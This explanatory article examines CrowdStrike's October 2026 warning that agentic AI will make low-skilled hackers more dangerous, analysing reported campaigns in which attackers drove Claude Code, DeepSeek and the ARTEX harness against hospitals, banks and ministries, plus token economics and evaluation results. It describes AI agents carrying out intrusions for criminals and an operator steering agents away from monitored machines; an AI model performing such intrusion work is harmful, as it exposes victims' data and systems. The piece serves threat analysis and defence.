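# CrowdStrike's October 2026 warning that agentic AI will make low-skilled hackers more dangerous

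## What did CrowdStrike warn about in October 2026?

On 21 October 2026, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike published a report on attackers who use AI agents to break into computer networks. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, set up to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The next day, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive covered the report and relayed the company's forecast that people with little hacking skill will probably become much more dangerous within a year.

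CrowdStrike warned that "low-skilled hackers" are "likely to become a lot more dangerous" in the next twelve months, according to a single line under the headline of *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). The article prints this line without quotation marks. It is Cybersecurity Dive's paraphrase, so its exact wording should not be given too much weight.

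The sentences Geller quotes from CrowdStrike are about the present. The company wrote that in 2026 it had documented several incidents in which threat actors (people or groups that carry out cyberattacks) went beyond having AI write tools for them and ran "agentic campaigns in which AI agents make decisions and execute commands". The report covers four threat actors, two with sophisticated software around their models and two with simpler software. The latter two still got into "numerous organizations", and CrowdStrike concluded from their success that the "primary barrier" to scaling up such campaigns is not the difficulty of building the software but the token budget, which is roughly the amount of model use an attacker can pay for.

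### CrowdStrike and what it can see

CrowdStrike is a publicly traded company based in Austin, Texas. Its main product, Falcon, is security software. Customers install a small program on their laptops and servers that continuously sends records of events, such as logins and newly started programs, to CrowdStrike's cloud, where software and human analysts look for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike (2025) calls this program an "agent", an older use of the word that has nothing to do with AI. Many people outside the field know the company because a faulty Falcon update in July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

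The quoted sentences credit the findings to CrowdStrike Intelligence. The company's Counter Adversary Operations team consists of that unit and OverWatch, whose "threat hunters" search customers' data for intruders. In presenting its August 2026 *Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) said it tracks more than 290 named adversaries. In those names, PANDA marks a group that the company links to China, CHOLLIMA one that it links to North Korea, and SPIDER criminals after money. The hunters work from about seven trillion events a day, according to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026). CrowdStrike also monitors the criminal underground for its customers and sells incident response, in which its staff go into an organisation after a break-in to reconstruct what happened.

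This lets CrowdStrike see in detail what intruders do on machines that run its software, but it sees much less of attacks on organisations that buy their security elsewhere or buy none. The figures in its reports come from what it calls proprietary threat intelligence, so outsiders cannot check them.

### Agents, harnesses and tokens

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that connects it to tools, files and networks. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a plumber for Thursday for less than £150. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools: a web search, an email account and a calendar. The model writes a search query. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then writes an email to three firms. One firm is unavailable on Thursday and another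 charges £200, so the model writes an acceptance to the third firm and then a calendar entry. Nobody told the agent what to do if a firm was unavailable. A chatbot given the same request would have produced a list of plumbers and perhaps a draft email, leaving the person to do the rest.

Companies use the same loop for ordinary work. They run so many agents that, in the first quarter of 2026, agents triggered suspicious-activity leads for CrowdStrike's hunters at 2.5 times the rate that people did, Expert Insights reported. A simple harness may be little more than a model in a loop with permission to run commands, while an elaborate one may divide the work among several agents that share a record of their findings.

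AI companies measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, small units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Agents get through far more of them than chats do, because a model typically keeps no memory between steps and the harness has to send it the record of the job again each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a job of 100 steps makes the model read about 5 million tokens in total, and a job of 200 steps about 20 million. (Many companies charge less for repeated text, and a good harness trims the record, so actual bills grow more slowly than this.)

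Intrusions can far exceed these numbers. Eight days after the October report, CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), about a group that the company links to China. Trent (2026) reports in *ARTEX at Scale* that planning alone took roughly 1.4 billion input tokens in one of the group's intrusions, which is about a billion words, or the text of ten thousand long books.

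Attackers sometimes hijack someone else's access to a model instead of paying for tokens, which is called "LLMjacking". In one case CrowdStrike describes, the attackers generated nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. An attacker's token budget is therefore whatever model use they can buy or otherwise obtain.

Like CrowdStrike, Heelan treats tokens as the scarce input. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes experiments in which agents running on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, both well behind the models of late 2026, built more than 40 exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw) across six scenarios. Heelan concluded that we should start assuming that token throughput, rather than the number of hackers employed, will soon limit what a state or a criminal group can break into. That conclusion is about organisations that already employ hackers,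 so it leaves open how much a person without hacking skills could do with the same tokens.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system or network, together with what the intruder does there. Most intrusions follow similar steps. The intruder looks for a way in (reconnaissance) and gets onto a first machine (initial access), often with a stolen password. That machine seldom has what the intruder wants, so they collect more passwords, try to gain an administrator's rights, and spread to other machines in the same network (lateral movement). Finally, they do what they broke in to do, such as copying secrets or locking files for ransom.

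Breakout time is the time from an intruder's first access to their first lateral movement. Defenders watch it closely because an intruder is much easier to remove from one machine than from fifty. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in its *Global Threat Report* that breakout time for criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. The company called this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

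Attackers who use agents still follow this sequence. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers had agents automate intrusions across several platforms with standard tools. They did this work for Palo Alto Networks, a competitor of CrowdStrike.

### Low-skilled attackers before agents

For this forecast, a low-skilled attacker is best defined as someone who could not carry out the same intrusion without other people's tools or help. Such attackers were doing damage long before AI. Quartz points out that most hacking needs little sophistication because people choose "password" as their password, click on links in fraudulent emails and give bank details to strangers on the phone.

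Low-skilled hackers could also buy tools and access from other criminals. Some developers rent out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files, for a share of the proceeds. Others, called access brokers, break into systems and sell the access. In Latin America alone, CrowdStrike identified 107 brokers advertising logins for 428 organisations, as well as Spanish-language Telegram channels that spread malware, stolen passwords and hacking tutorials.

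The market offered less help with the middle of an intrusion. A bought login puts the buyer on one machine in an unfamiliar network, and rented ransomware is useful once the buyer has reached the machines that matter. In between, someone has to work out what the network contains and try something else when the first attempt fails. A tutorial helps only as long as the network resembles the one in the tutorial. Few people can do this work, and ThreatDown, a security vendor, argues that this scarcity has held down the number of serious attacks for more than a decade: dozens of active ransomware groups have rarely managed more than a few hundred attacks a month between them.

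Chatbots filled a little of the gap. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a survey by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, dealt mostly with AI as a tool that human hackers could use to write a script or an email. It treated autonomy, the ability to string several actions together without a human, as a further question. CrowdStrike (2025) wrote that "lower-skilled adversaries" were using AI to generate scripts, solve technical problems and develop malware, tasks that had once required expertise. In August 2026, according to Cyber Daily (2026), the company again argued that AI was making attacks easier for less-skilled hackers, though its examples were still mostly pieces of code "likely written by LLMs".

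CrowdStrike had been saying for over a year that AI helps unskilled hackers. The October warning differs because it includes a deadline and concerns agents that run the commands themselves, which a novice with a chatbot still had to do by hand.

### What the forecast leaves open

The published line does not define "low-skilled", and CrowdStrike's earlier terms, "lower-skilled" and "less-skilled", are comparatives that could cover very different people. They could include both a teenager with a downloaded kit who has never completed an intrusion and a working criminal who is competent with rented ransomware but could not write any. An agent might enable the teenager to succeed, while the criminal, who already succeeds sometimes, would mainly gain more victims per week.

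The success of the two groups with simpler harnesses supports the forecast only to the extent that the people behind them lacked skill, and the sentences quoted from CrowdStrike don't show whether they did. An expert may well choose a simple harness because it is enough for the job. The phrase "even without detailed instructions" in Geller's headline suggests that the agents worked out a good deal on their own, but short instructions can also come from someone who knows exactly what to ask for. And if tokens are the main barrier, attackers with money or stolen model access will benefit most, and some of them are already highly skilled.

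"More dangerous" is even vaguer. It could mean more victims, since one person can use agents to attack many organisations at once. This reading is the easiest to check and best fits CrowdStrike's remark about scaling, although "numerous organizations" doesn't specify how many. ThreatDown puts the old ceiling at a few hundred ransomware attacks a month, so even a moderate influx of newcomers should be noticeable.

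It could also mean that low-skilled attackers get into organisations whose defences used to keep them out. That would be the more alarming change, but it is difficult to establish because investigators judge an intruder's skill largely from the commands they find. When an agent has issued those commands, their quality no longer indicates that the intruder is skilled.

The damage to each victim can also grow, even if the number of victims stays the same. An attacker who does not understand what an agent is doing could wreck systems they only meant to hold for ransom.

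"More dangerous" may mean faster, which is the reading closest to what CrowdStrike had been stressing in the weeks before. SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026), based on a September interview with Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of Counter Adversary Operations, emphasizes faster tooling more than any new technique. Breakout time would be the obvious measure, but the published average includes criminals of every skill level, so it could fall because experts got faster even if novices did not.

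It is unclear from the line in Cybersecurity Dive which of these readings is correct, and neither "a lot" nor "likely" is quantified. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent, but there is no sign that Cybersecurity Dive's paraphrase follows that convention.

The deadline is the only reasonably exact part of the warning. Twelve months from the report's publication is around 21 October 2027. Checking the prediction fairly then would require a count of what low-skilled attackers achieved in the year before the warning, and a way to distinguish them from other attackers.

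## What had CrowdStrike seen attackers do with AI agents?

All four threat actors in the October report had left their attack servers open to anyone on the web, so CrowdStrike's researchers could look through the attackers' files and see which models the groups used and what their agents did. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED story about the findings, the attacks took place between May and August 2026. One group worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Nobody had reported on any of these groups before.

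An attacker's server is much better evidence than the traces an intruder leaves on a victim's machine, because it can also hold the harness and the operator's instructions, which show more directly who did what. But CrowdStrike could only study groups careless enough to leave their servers open. More careful attackers may use agents quite differently, and CrowdStrike would not find them this way.

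Attackers do not compromise every organisation they target. A target may be only a name on a list, or a login page where someone tried a few passwords. Attackers have compromised an organisation only once they are inside, and even then the damage can range from one hijacked website to the theft of every file.

### Health-care organisations in Argentina

The group that worked in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 health-care organisations in Argentina. CrowdStrike saw evidence that the group stole passwords and medical records from at least one of them. The evidence that Bot Mutiny describes does not show that all 15 lost patient files, though a headline from the newspaper Clarín, repeated in Cedar News' *Crecen los ciberataque con agentes de IA en Argentina* (2026), could suggest this by mentioning the 15 break-ins and the stolen records together.

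The group built its own harness, modelled on those for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). A "Supervisor" agent directed the steps of an attack and an "Executor" agent carried them out. The Supervisor ran in Claude Code, software from the American AI company Anthropic that lets its Claude models work with files and run commands. The group used two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, along with V4 Pro from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download.

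In a human crew, an experienced member usually decides what to try next. This group had given much of that job to the Supervisor, which makes it the clearest example among the four of an agent doing the part of an intrusion that novices find hardest. But the people behind it were probably not novices, because building a harness like this requires knowing how to split an intrusion into tasks and how to keep two agents working on them for a long time.

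It is harder to tell how much the agents increased the group's output. Fifteen victims in at most four months is about four a month. Criminals were already reaching that rate without agents, since ThreatDown's old ceiling for ransomware works out at perhaps five to ten attacks a month for each group. The comparison is rough, because the Argentine group may have done all its work in two weeks and may have had victims that CrowdStrike never found. It would also help to know how many people were involved, because four victims a month would be impressive for one person but unremarkable for a gang of ten.

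### Government targets in Brazil and Colombia

The Chinese-speaking group also built its own harnesses. The harness guided Claude Code through reconnaissance, but a person chose the course of action before the agent attacked on its own. The group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia. It also targeted private organisations in Brazil and the United States, in sectors including biotech, food and drink, retail and travel, but Bot Mutiny's summary does not report that it breached any of them.

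The group relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the ones used in Argentina. Nothing in the summary suggests that CrowdStrike considers the group an arm of the Chinese state, and the group does not have one of the company's PANDA names. The group may have hit a mix of sectors because it chose whatever targets looked easy, but a spy agency seeking many kinds of information could produce the same pattern.

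The published description doesn't make clear how much skill the human's one decision required. If the agent returned raw reconnaissance results, the person choosing needed the kind of judgement that often lets an expert tell which weaknesses are worth pursuing. If it returned a short list with a recommendation at the top, almost anyone could have chosen. The difference matters a good deal for the forecast.

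### The two groups with simpler harnesses

The forecast about low-skilled attackers depends most on the Russian-speaking and Indonesian-speaking groups. CrowdStrike judged that both showed less technical skill than the other two groups, and that the Indonesian-speaking group was the least sophisticated of the four. Both used basic, publicly available harnesses and "skills", which are probably ready-made instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

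The Indonesian-speaking group compromised multiple Indonesian government domains, a Bangladeshi government domain and some private-sector targets. The Russian-speaking group, which seems to have been after money, also compromised multiple targets, but Bot Mutiny doesn't name them. Bot Mutiny mentions no stolen data or ransom payments for either group. It gives much less detail on these two groups than on Argentina, even though the phrase "numerous organizations" refers to their victims.

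A compromised government domain may be a ministry's internal network or a district office's neglected website. Several domains may also share one server, in which case a single break-in would add several entries to the list. Hackers with little skill were defacing government websites long before language models existed. If the Indonesian-speaking group mostly got into neglected websites, its agents helped it do what novices could already do, perhaps faster and more often. The evidence for the warning would be much stronger if the group had spread through internal networks.

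"Less technical skill" is relative here, because CrowdStrike was comparing these two groups with people who build their own systems of agents. A competent criminal could easily look unsophisticated next to such people. Both groups could still count as low-skilled attackers in the sense defined earlier, since they used other people's tools. To show that they *needed* those tools, CrowdStrike would have to know what they had managed before they had agents, and nothing in the coverage goes back that far.

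Still, the Indonesian-speaking group is the best single piece of evidence for the forecast. CrowdStrike ranked it last for sophistication, it used tools that anyone can get, and it broke into government systems in two countries. That makes it fairly likely that agents already help people well below expert level. The case is weaker evidence that such people are about to become "a lot" more dangerous, because the harm the group did this summer is so poorly described.

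### What the groups had in common

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told WIRED that the groups used ordinary security problems the victims could have prevented, rather than new exploits or previously unknown flaws. AI let them do this quickly and in large volume. People did some of the initial probing, then had the AI carry out the hacking. All four groups found ways to keep their agents running on their own for relatively long periods, but Meyers said a human was still visible behind the attacks.

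This fits the idea that AI makes low-skilled attackers "more dangerous" by letting them reach more victims. It gives little support to the more alarming idea that they can now get past defences that used to stop them. An organisation that had fixed the usual problems might have been safe from all four groups.

In almost all cases the attackers used older models rather than the best available. Meyers pointed out that legitimate users do the same to save money. This may be the most important detail in the account for a twelve-month forecast, because the attacks between May and August don't show the limit of what agents could do even then. A group that succeeded only against neglected systems in 2026 could do better in 2027 with the same modest skills by switching to a better model, provided it can get and pay for one.

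CrowdStrike observed that groups with sophisticated harnesses and groups with simple ones both got into their targets, and it inferred that token budget is a bigger barrier to scaling than engineering. The comparison is looser than that conclusion suggests, because the four groups attacked different countries and sectors and did not all use the same models. There is also no published count of failed attempts, so nobody outside CrowdStrike can work out a success rate. An elaborate harness might produce three times as many victims as a simple one for the same money, or the same number.

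The observation does support the more limited claim that attackers don't have to build an elaborate harness to break into poorly maintained systems with agents. CrowdStrike's other cases show that attackers may also be able to get an elaborate harness without building it themselves.

### One attacker and the South Korean banks

ARTEX is an AI agent for automated penetration testing. A Chinese security engineer with the handle Autumn published it in 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub for anyone to download. It has no language model of its own and connects to outside ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Its GitHub page has a warning not to run it against real online systems, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

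On 7 October, two weeks before the warning, CrowdStrike reported that someone had done that. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign against financial institutions in which the attacker stole data. Since late September, at least nine South Korean banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local media. Shinhan Bank said the personal information of about 25,000 customers was compromised, and KB Kookmin Bank said the personal information of 119 customers had leaked.

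These numbers are useful because they come from the banks and the press rather than from CrowdStrike. But the count of nine may include attacks by other people, and not all nine targeted banks were necessarily compromised. The best-supported result is that attackers obtained customer data from two banks. The difference between 25,000 people and 119 shows that the number of banks attacked is a poor measure of harm.

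CrowdStrike found records of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code. It concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one session, someone asked Claude to write a résumé for a security researcher, using the personal details of a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought the details were probably the attacker's, but Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, notes that the company could not confirm this. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

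The attacker's requests matter more to the forecast than their identity. They asked Claude where hackers usually sell stolen Korean data and asked for help finding Telegram groups that trade in it. An established data thief would probably know this already, so the requests suggest the attacker was new to at least the selling side of the business. The résumé, if accurate, shows that they had some training in security and might have been able to do part of the work by hand. But résumés are sometimes padded, in which case this one is no evidence of skill.

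The attacker may well have been a moderately trained person with no criminal experience, and such people may gain more from agents than complete beginners do. They know enough to set up the software and notice when it has gone wrong, but without agents they would not have the time or breadth of knowledge to attack a whole country's banks. Meyers told reporters that the case was significant because AI let "one human" target many organisations in a very short time, a point about scale that could apply to an expert too.

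### VAPOR PANDA and more than 200 targets

Autumn withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's post about the banks. An FBI alert said that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). On 17 October, a far more experienced group started using ARTEX.

CrowdStrike calls this group VAPOR PANDA and first identified it in February 2021. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that it overlaps with a group the security company Trend Micro tracks as Earth Estries. The group used to concentrate on governments, think tanks and the energy sector. Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike had never seen it use AI tools before.

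The campaign targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines, and 19 American organisations in fields such as pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and defence. CrowdStrike followed a single ARTEX controller, the server from which the operator ran the agents, for 11 days, until 27 or 28 October, and published its account on the 29th. In that time, the agents run from that controller targeted organisations in at least 14 countries.

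CrowdStrike confirmed that VAPOR PANDA was active inside nine organisations after breaking in. There it installed a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return later. The group also tried passwords or scanned for logins in at least 12 others. For most of the rest, around 180 organisations, the coverage shows only that the group targeted them. The nine confirmed break-ins are less than 5 per cent of the more than 200 targets. The true share could be higher, because CrowdStrike can only confirm break-ins it can detect, but "attacked 200 organisations" is a misleading description of what the group achieved.

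The nine still matter more than most entries on such a list. The group carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. It probably also got into a third Latin American foreign ministry. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports these details and adds that neither CrowdStrike nor the news site BleepingComputer cited confirmation from any government or victim.

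As in the earlier cases, the attackers exposed their own records. Their controller was intermittently open to outsiders, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from it. ARTEX has a main agent that hands tasks to planning and worker agents, and all of them share a record of what they have learned. VAPOR PANDA ran it mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. When one way in failed, the agents tried another, using the enormous number of tokens mentioned earlier.

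The transcripts also contain instructions in Chinese, marked as coming from a person. This operator stepped in to make decisions. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, the operator once told the agents to concentrate on machines without CrowdStrike's software. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied login material from a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory and from what the operator described as a 2024 email leak. The agents used it to read mailboxes and reach the internal network.

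A beginner who downloaded ARTEX would have had neither the old files nor the sense of where defenders were watching, because both come from years of earlier espionage. The agents did much of the work in the Greek case, but the operator already had a large part of the advantage before using them.

CrowdStrike thought ARTEX allowed "a small team to pursue a wider target set than manual operations would support". It did not think the group had changed its mission of gaining access it can use later. Cornelißen reports that the company also stressed how much of such a setup an attacker can assemble from public components and ordinary model subscriptions. People with far less experience could therefore put together similar tools, as the attacks on the South Korean banks had already suggested.

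Two very different operators used the same harness in these campaigns. VAPOR PANDA got into foreign ministries, while the other attacker got customer data from banks. I would not conclude from these results alone that experience made the difference, because the attackers also wanted different things and used different models, and VAPOR PANDA probably had a much larger budget. The Greek case is better evidence because its transcripts show what the experienced operator contributed.

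### Which cases concern low-skilled attackers?

| Case | Apparent skill | Harness | Human role | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish- and English-speaking group | High | Elaborate, built by the group | Built the harness and left the steps of the attack to a Supervisor agent | At least 15 Argentine health-care organisations compromised, with evidence of stolen records from at least one |
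| Chinese-speaking group | High | Elaborate, built by the group | Chose the course of attack after reconnaissance | Government targets in Brazil and Colombia compromised |
| Russian-speaking group | Lower | Simple, publicly available | Probably some early probing | Multiple targets compromised |
| Indonesian-speaking group | Lowest of the four | Simple, publicly available | Probably some early probing | Indonesian and Bangladeshi government domains and some private targets compromised |
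| Attacker on South Korean banks | Unclear | ARTEX, publicly available | Directed the agents and looked for places to sell data | Data stolen; two banks reported leaks |
| VAPOR PANDA | High | ARTEX, publicly available | Supplied old logins and stepped in at decision points | Activity inside nine organisations, out of more than 200 targeted |

Only the cases of the Russian-speaking and Indonesian-speaking groups are direct evidence about low-skilled attackers. The person who attacked the South Korean banks may belong with them, depending on how one reads the résumé. In the other three cases, capable people used agents to do more. Those cases are also worrying, but they would be just as likely if agents didn't help novices.

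They still provide some indirect evidence about novices, through the tools. An elaborate harness doesn't necessarily mean a skilled user, even though in the October report the skilled groups had the elaborate harnesses and the less skilled groups had simple ones. One engineer did the difficult work of building ARTEX, and everyone who downloaded it benefited. If someone published the harness from the Argentine attacks, less-skilled criminals could have a Supervisor agent too. They would still lack VAPOR PANDA's collection of old leaks, and perhaps the ability to tell when the Supervisor was wrong.

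The dates limit which of these cases CrowdStrike could have based its warning on. The four groups are in the report itself. CrowdStrike had published the South Korean case two weeks earlier, so that case may have influenced the forecast even though it is not one of the four. VAPOR PANDA's campaign can hardly have been a basis for the report, which covers attacks between May and August, because the campaign began only four days before the report came out and mostly took place afterwards.

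Discussing the VAPOR PANDA case, CrowdStrike also predicted that more China-linked groups would adopt frameworks like ARTEX within the next twelve months, Cornelißen writes. This prediction covers the same period as the warning about low-skilled hackers, but it concerns professionals. Arghire (2026) had already reported on 23 October, in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, that a second China-linked group, Storm-0940, had used ARTEX in a campaign against hundreds of organisations. If agent-driven intrusions rise sharply by October 2027, some of the increase will probably come from groups like these, and that part would not support the forecast about novices.

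## How can an agent stand in for skill an attacker lacks?

Much of a hacker's skill is in dealing with things that don't work. Passwords have expired, tools fail on an unexpected version of Windows, and a promising machine holds nothing useful. An expert may get past such problems in minutes, while a novice often gets stuck. An agent can help because its model receives the result of each step and can try something else if that step fails.

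### From a goal to a series of steps

Suppose a novice buys a login to a company's network and tells an agent to find customer records. The model picks a first step, such as finding out which other machines the login can reach. The harness carries out that step and returns the result. The model then tries one of those machines, but its tool stops with an error message the novice wouldn't understand. The model's training data included many such messages, so it can often work out the cause, alter the tool and run it again. If the tool still fails, the model picks another machine. It continues until it finds the records, has nothing left to try or reaches the operator's spending limit.

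The novice in this example never needed to know which step usually comes next, what the error meant or how to alter the tool. The agent also takes over the more tedious work of keeping track. Someone who attacks fifty organisations by hand has to remember which passwords they have tried where and which machines they have searched. A harness can store this in a file and give the model the relevant part when needed.

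Tests suggest that agents can now carry out long attacks. The British government's AI Security Institute built The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It also solved 73 per cent of the institute's separate "expert" tasks, a level the institute associates with at least ten years' experience.

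Later models are better at recovering from failure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a test of whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, which requires planning, adaptation and recovery. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools when they attacked a harder simulated network. The repairs are especially relevant to novices, who can download a tool but are stuck when it breaks.

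Experts set up all these tests, so the results don't show how much a novice could do with an agent. But the models had no human help once a run started. If someone else has already packaged the harness, a novice may have little to do beyond stating the goal.

### Why a broad goal can be enough

A hacking tutorial fails once the victim's network differs from the one its author had in mind. An agent works out the details of the attack after examining the network, so the operator doesn't have to supply them in advance.

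OpenAI treats this ability as a warning sign. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal", or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November 2026, but the rating alone doesn't show which of the two abilities it was based on.

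An agent can work from a broad goal only if it can tell whether it is getting closer. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that the AI Security Institute found extra computing most useful where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Extra computing made little difference where feedback was missing or late. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the standard computing budget.

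Many steps in an intrusion give quick, clear feedback. A password works or it doesn't, and a command returns a list of files or an error. An agent can therefore guess wrong a hundred times and still succeed on the next try, as long as nobody is watching. A novice could in principle do the same by hand, but would be slower, understand less of each result and probably give up sooner.

### What the operator still has to supply

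Agents should be worse at replacing skills that an attacker uses without quick feedback. Staying unnoticed is the clearest example. A security team that spots an intruder doesn't alert them, and may watch for a while before acting. An experienced attacker has learned from past failures which actions attract attention. Dekel and Fakterman found that the agents in the real campaigns they tracked left distinct traces, which suggests that those agents were not especially discreet. The test results are weak evidence about discretion, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms.

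An agent may have similar trouble judging what a find is worth. It can confirm that it has copied a database, but it may be unable to tell whether the records are current, whether they are decoys or whether anyone would pay for them. The operator finds out weeks later or not at all. The attacker on the South Korean banks had this problem when they asked Claude where to sell the data. Making money from a break-in also involves obstacles outside the computer.

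The operator also has to choose the target and notice when the agent has gone wrong. If an agent reports that it has "gained full control of the network", an expert can ask for proof and judge it, while a novice mostly has to trust the report. Being unable to check matters less to someone who attacks a hundred organisations and doesn't care which ones they breach than to someone who needs to get into one particular ministry.

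Finally, the operator needs a model that will do the work. AI companies try to prevent misuse through training, filters and account checks, but these safeguards do not stop all of it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for prohibited help with hacking.

### Three ways agents could add to the danger

An agent might let a novice do something they could not do before, such as spread from one machine through an unfamiliar network. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the improvement AI brings over the other tools a person could use. The right comparison here is with a novice who has the kits commonly sold on criminal markets, because a comparison with someone who has no tools would overstate the uplift.

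An agent might also let a novice use their existing methods on many more targets. Suppose those methods are simple and work on one organisation in a hundred. By hand, the novice tries a hundred organisations a month and gets into one. If an agent tries 2,000 a month with the same methods, the novice gets into 20 without becoming more skilled, though well-run organisations are in no greater danger than before.

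Experts can do more with agents too. SiliconANGLE's September interview with Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike describes an intrusion in which an agent working for VAULT PANDA, a group CrowdStrike links to China, ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. That is about one every three seconds, far faster than a person could type them. Meyers said CrowdStrike watched the agent "learn in real time". VAPOR PANDA's use of ARTEX to pursue more than 200 organisations is another example.

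Only changes in what novices can do, and how often they do it, support CrowdStrike's forecast. The VAULT PANDA case still shows how fast the software can work. A novice's agent could issue commands just as quickly, but speed would help less if the commands were badly chosen.

The October cases are better evidence of more attacks than of new abilities, because novices could already exploit many of the ordinary security problems involved. The institute's tests show that agents are technically able to do much harder things. But there is no well-documented case of a real novice using an agent to do something hard.

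Experts may well gain more from agents than novices do, because they can supply the judgement that agents lack. The gap between experts and novices would then widen, even as novices became more dangerous. This would be consistent with the forecast, which is only that low-skilled hackers will be more dangerous than they are now.

### Is the token budget the main barrier?

CrowdStrike claims that the main barrier to scaling is the token budget, not engineering. As Geller quotes it, the company bases this claim on the two groups that succeeded with simple harnesses. Their success does show that attackers can manage without elaborate engineering against some targets, as do the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked.

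The conclusion about tokens doesn't follow from this. Once engineering is no longer the main barrier, money could be, but so could the model's ability, the operator's judgement or the supply of badly defended organisations. To show that money matters most, someone would have to give the same attackers more tokens, keep the targets and the model the same, and check whether break-ins rose by more than they would with, say, a better model. CrowdStrike has reported no such comparison from the attacks.

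The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the same two simulated networks with different token budgets. Models got further with larger budgets, and the researchers saw no point at which this stopped. The institute also has shorter tasks that each test a particular hacking skill. Models solved around 8 per cent of these only when they had at least 10 million tokens, so an attacker who stopped at a smaller budget would have failed at them.

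More tokens help an attacker, but with sharply diminishing returns against any one target. The AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million tokens give an agent a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a network and each doubling adds 5 points. To reach 40 per cent, the attacker would have to double the budget four times, to 160 million tokens. If the attacker instead used 10 million tokens on each of 16 similar networks, about three break-ins would succeed on average.

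This partly supports CrowdStrike's claim, which was about *scaling*. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible should spread their tokens over many targets, and spending twice as much then yields roughly twice as many victims until the easy targets run out. Tokens are a poor investment for an attacker who wants to breach one well-defended organisation, and a better model or an experienced partner would probably help more.

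The choice of model makes a large difference even with the same number of tokens. With up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds results for two models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the models used against the Argentine health-care organisations, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than the best models of its time. Once models stalled, more tokens helped them little, and the institute could not tell whether they lacked a particular hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

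The prices are even further apart than the results:

| Model | Approximate cost of a 100-million-token run | Such runs for $1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 |

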